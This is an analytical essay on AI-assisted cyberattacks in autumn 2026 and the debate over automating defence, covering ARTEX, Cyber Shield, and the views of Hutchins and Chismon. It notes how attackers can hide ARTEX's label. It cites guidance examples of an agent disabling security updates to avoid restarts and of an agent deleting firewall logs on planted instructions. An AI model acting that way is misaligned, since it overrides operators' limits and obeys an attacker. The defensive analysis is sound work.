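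The European Commission was one of the victims of an AI-assisted attack. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, after an initial investigation. The Commission did not name the tool, but Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) cites a press report that the EU's own security team had identified it as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, and the public accounts don't separate the disruption this caused from any damage the attackers did.

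### The rise in autumn 2026

In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The American agencies soon gave similar accounts. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX, which it calls "agentic offensive frameworks", at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI warned that similar campaigns had been hitting organisations around the world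 since at least October. Its notice refers to AI as "super intelligence", the label US agencies now use for AI in general, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026).

None of the three agencies published a count showing how large the rise was. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Part of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising the tools. ARTEX sometimes includes its own name in the label it sends to the servers it contacts, so an investigator who knows to look for "artex" will find attacks that would have seemed ordinary in August. Attackers can avoid this by changing the label to something harmless-sounding, such as "security-scan", which would make any count too low.

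It is also easy to blame AI for incidents without evidence. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found nothing linking the tool to a series of American outages in mid-November, which affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several large banks at about the time of the FBI's first alert.

The agencies broadly agree on how these attacks work. CISA found that the frameworks use familiar methods to exploit familiar weaknesses, but hit more targets and work faster. The British centre thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, likewise describes attackers as trading stealth for speed. The FBI agreed about the noise but warned that the attacks leave little time for a coordinated response. Responding to an alert about this kind of intruder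 is therefore often harder than detecting the intrusion.

### When the defence causes the outage

The best-known failure of defensive software is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The company sent its customers a small update describing a new kind of malicious behaviour to look for. The update made CrowdStrike's software try to read 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. Because the software ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and often crashed it again at every restart.

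CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The outage was caused by a programming and testing failure, not a decision by a trained model. It is still relevant to the dispute because CrowdStrike designed such updates to reach customers quickly, so that they could keep up with new attacks. Any system that can act across thousands of organisations within minutes can also repeat a mistake across all of them in that time. Releasing the update to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault while it affected few machines, but CrowdStrike had not done this. It later introduced staged releases.

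Wrong detections have disabled working systems too. After an update in April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus and quarantined it. Computers lost their network connections or kept restarting, and some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries. In September 2012, Sophos's antivirus software flagged programs as malware, including its own updater. Where it removed the updater, the software could no longer fetch the correction automatically.

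In January 2023, a faulty Microsoft Defender rule deleted shortcuts from Windows desktops and menus. The programs were intact, but many users could not find them, and Microsoft's repair tool restored only some of the shortcuts.

These failures all came from updates or fixed detection rules. Rice and colleagues knew of no learned responders in production, so the lack of comparable outages from learned responders is weak evidence that they are safe. In the Swedish trial, the automated defenders' needless shutdowns often did more harm than the attack would have.

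### The case for Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is the British government's plan for AI agents that find and contain threats at machine speed. The National Cyber Security Centre is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Futurescot, red agents would look for weaknesses and blue agents would defend systems in real time. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, says the agents would act within limits set by each organisation, the government or regulators, and share what they learned with agents elsewhere. Automated workflows would also take national measures, such as blocking a malicious domain.

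The argument from speed is that if an intruder can break out in half an hour or less, a team that needs an hour to assemble will arrive too late, and adding more people won't help much at night. Attackers with agents can also work on hundreds of targets at once. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that an attacking agent can be useful without being more skilled than a person if it is faster or can attack on a larger scale.

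Sharing information may be an even better reason for a national system. Suppose attackers steal a software supplier's password and try it on 200 councils, one every minute. If the tenth council's agent recognises the attack and the others block the password five minutes later, about 185 councils will have blocked it before the attackers reach them. No council could get this benefit by improving only its own response. Sharing might help against attacks like the ConnectWise case, where attackers went from one service to thousands of connected accounts.

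However, the system these arguments support does not yet exist. Haigh wrote that it "faces significant delivery challenges" and that the government could not build it alone. Shared decisions would also need the staged release that CrowdStrike's update lacked, and each stage would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

### Hutchins on slow remediation

Hutchins's main objection is that faster analysis helps little if the organisation is slow to act on it. Removing an intruder can take days because the alert may first pass through triage, a formal incident report and a review. The security operations centre often needs other departments' approval to isolate a machine.

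The table compares hypothetical response times with the average breakout time of 29 minutes. In this example, triage takes an analyst 15 minutes and an agent one minute, approval takes 30 minutes, and the isolation command takes one minute.

| Arrangement | Minutes from alert to isolation |
|---|---|
| Analyst triages, managers approve | 46 |
| Agent triages, managers approve | 32 |
| Analyst triages and may isolate at once | 16 |
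| A fixed rule isolates the machine | 1 |

Given these times, authorising the analyst to isolate machines saves more than twice as much time as giving the analyst's work to an agent. If an organisation's analysts already had that authority, triage would account for most of the delay, and an agent would be the better way to reduce it.

Hutchins wants a fixed rule for alerts that are almost never false, such as those for credential dumping, in which an intruder copies stored password data from a computer's memory. If an administrator has logged in to that computer remotely, the copied data may let the intruder log in elsewhere as the administrator. Ordinary users don't dump credentials by accident, so Hutchins would have the software immediately isolate the computer and lock the account. He argues that a wrongly isolated laptop can go back online, while nobody can undo a ransomware attack.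 Most commercial security products can already isolate computers and lock accounts this way without a language model.

He would rather prevent the theft. Windows can keep password data in an area that the intruder cannot read, and give every computer a different local administrator password. Firewalls can stop office computers from connecting to one another when they don't need to. These measures work even against the 27-second breakout, which is too fast for the one-minute rule in the table.

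This is a strong case for fixing basic weaknesses before buying an AI defender. It is less convincing as a case against using agents at all, because many intrusions raise no alert as clear as credential dumping. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers are taking over service accounts and access tokens whose use blends into normal business activity. A person or a system then has to work out whether a valid login really came from the account's owner. An intruder who knows about an automatic rule could also trigger it deliberately on many machines to lock out staff.

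AI can also help with prevention. The Cyber Shield plan includes finding and repairing weaknesses, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems among the ways defenders can use AI. Hutchins's criticism applies mainly to products that offer faster triage as a substitute for prevention.

### Do attackers rarely use AI?

Hutchins also claimed that most attackers had not adopted generative AI and that AI-automated attacks were "extremely rare". He reasoned that criminals choose whatever is cheap and good enough, and already had fast automation. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds without any AI. Criminals could also buy ready-made malware or access to a company's network, so they had little reason to build their own tools.

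The autumn reports show that attacks involving AI agents were not "extremely rare" by the end of 2026. They don't contradict the narrower claim that most attackers still manage without AI agents, because none of the agencies estimated the share of attacks that involved one. Some of the evidence also predates his essay. The FBI traces malicious use of ARTEX to August, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of bans doesn't measure successful attacks, but Anthropic also found that its high-risk users were no longer distinguished by technical skill but by how they organised the AI's work.

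One of his arguments about cost held up especially poorly. From Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's range, he calculated that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several people instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's later successes on a harder range cost a median of $168. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* advised all organisations to reconsider their risk.

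Hutchins's recommended defences fare much better than his estimate of AI use. For the new attacks, CISA advises exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates promptly, using phishing-resistant logins, and giving accounts only the access they need. Hutchins wrote that "all bets are going to be off" for AI-run security centres if attackers adopted capable frameworks at scale. Attackers now seem to be doing so, but no published incident shows how such a centre performs against them.

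### Chismon on why defence is harder to automate

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes the new attacks seriously but doubts that defenders can respond in the same way. His September 2026 NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

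An attacker's agent can easily check whether a stolen password works, and try again if it doesn't. Defenders often have no such test, since a lack of alerts may mean that the intruder has left or has only stopped doing anything detectable. Defensive actions also affect systems that people are using. A patch can take down the remote-access service that staff need, and a firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for the result.

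The contrast Chismon draws between attack and defence is real, but he overstates it. The agent in the 2025 espionage campaign misjudged its own successes, and a defender can easily check whether an isolated laptop still reaches other machines. Waiting for approval can also do harm, though harm from an attack is easier to blame on somebody else. Chismon acknowledged that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's systems and a botched defence that did the same, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone."

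His conclusion is cautious rather than hostile to agents. Organisations should begin with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports, and judge other actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For two common responses, the answers might look like this:

| Test | Isolating one office laptop | Changing the main firewall's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One employee | Everyone who uses the connection |
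| Impact of a mistake | Some lost work | A business service may stop |
| Criticality | Usually low | High |
| Predictability | The same command has the same effect | The effect depends on other rules and software |
| Reversibility | Easy once somebody notices | Easy only after somebody finds the cause |

Hutchins and Chismon could both accept automatic isolation for the laptop. They disagree about more important systems, where Hutchins wants organisations to stop putting availability first and Chismon expects that a person will still have to decide. Chismon thinks that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and that organisations can't wait for agents to protect them.

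### Neglected systems

Cyber Shield's agents would have to work on whatever equipment organisations already own. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly broadly welcomed the plan but doubted that it could run at machine speed on such systems. They work for security companies, so they have an interest in what the government buys, but their objections are specific enough to judge.

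Michael Adjej of Illumio pointed to old equipment, slow patching and the cost of running AI in public services. A hospital might own a medical scanner whose manufacturer no longer provides updates. An agent could find a flaw in it in seconds, but there would be no patch to install, and isolating the scanner could force the hospital to cancel appointments. The hospital would need money to replace the scanner or to build a protected part of the network to keep using it in. Kevin Marriott of Immersive similarly asked who would deal with everything a national vulnerability scanner found.

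Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argued that organisations more often fail because of weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems than because of flaws that an agent would flag. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agreed that basic weaknesses came first but thought defenders could not wait for AI attacks to mature before adapting. Agents could still help find some of these weaknesses. The FBI reports that attacking agents succeed by combining several small configuration mistakes, so a defender's red agent could look for the same combinations, although it could not make an organisation fix them. Cyber Shield may therefore help well-run organisations sooner than those with neglected security, which need it most.

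### How much authority officials would give an agent

American agencies want faster containment. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA called for it in early December. The FBI, more specifically, wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, then have staff review the action.

But the bureau does not want everything automated. It published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and told organisations to check them before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign addresses and a harmless service may now be using one. Automatically blocking addresses on an old list could cut off a legitimate supplier.

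Other official advice on AI agents sounds much stricter. Joint guidance by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It warns against ever giving them broad access to critical systems. In one of its examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. In another, an agent installing patches also deletes the firewall's logs because a malicious employee slipped that request into its instructions.

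Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own guidance in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models behaved in unintended ways. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the centre advises human oversight of high-risk activities, short-lived credentials for each agent and a way to halt an agent immediately.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating automation and AI agents as the same thing. The FBI's containment can be carried out by a fixed rule of the kind Hutchins proposes, which needs no language model. The joint guidance concerns systems that interpret a goal and choose their own steps. An organisation could follow both by letting an agent investigate while a separate program isolates machines under conditions people approved beforehand.

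To guard against planted instructions, the FBI tells organisations to prevent any internal system that reads untrusted outside data from changing system settings without a person's approval. A language-model defender reads such data all the time, so if isolating a machine counts as changing its settings, the agent could not order it alone. That would conflict with the FBI's advice to make isolation automatic. The separate program would then have to act on evidence that the attacker's text cannot alter, such as a reliable credential-dumping alert, rather than on the agent's output.

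### Facts and acceptable disruption

Organisations could measure some of the facts in dispute. They can time each step between an alert and containment to find out whether triage or approval causes the delay. They can run an isolation rule for a month without letting it act and count how many healthy machines it would have cut off. Agencies could publish the number of incidents they examined and the share that involved AI agents, which would show how far Hutchins's claim about attackers still holds.

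Organisations can still make different decisions from the same measurements. Suppose a trial finds that a rule would wrongly isolate ten computers a month for half an hour each. An accountancy firm would lose about five hours of work and might accept that to reduce its risk of ransomware. A hospital might refuse, or it might exempt the computers that patients' care depends on and accept the risk that an intruder could use them.

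Responsibility also depends partly on who made the choice. A company can discipline an administrator who shuts down the wrong server, but if an agent does the same thing under a policy the board approved, the board has to answer for the policy.
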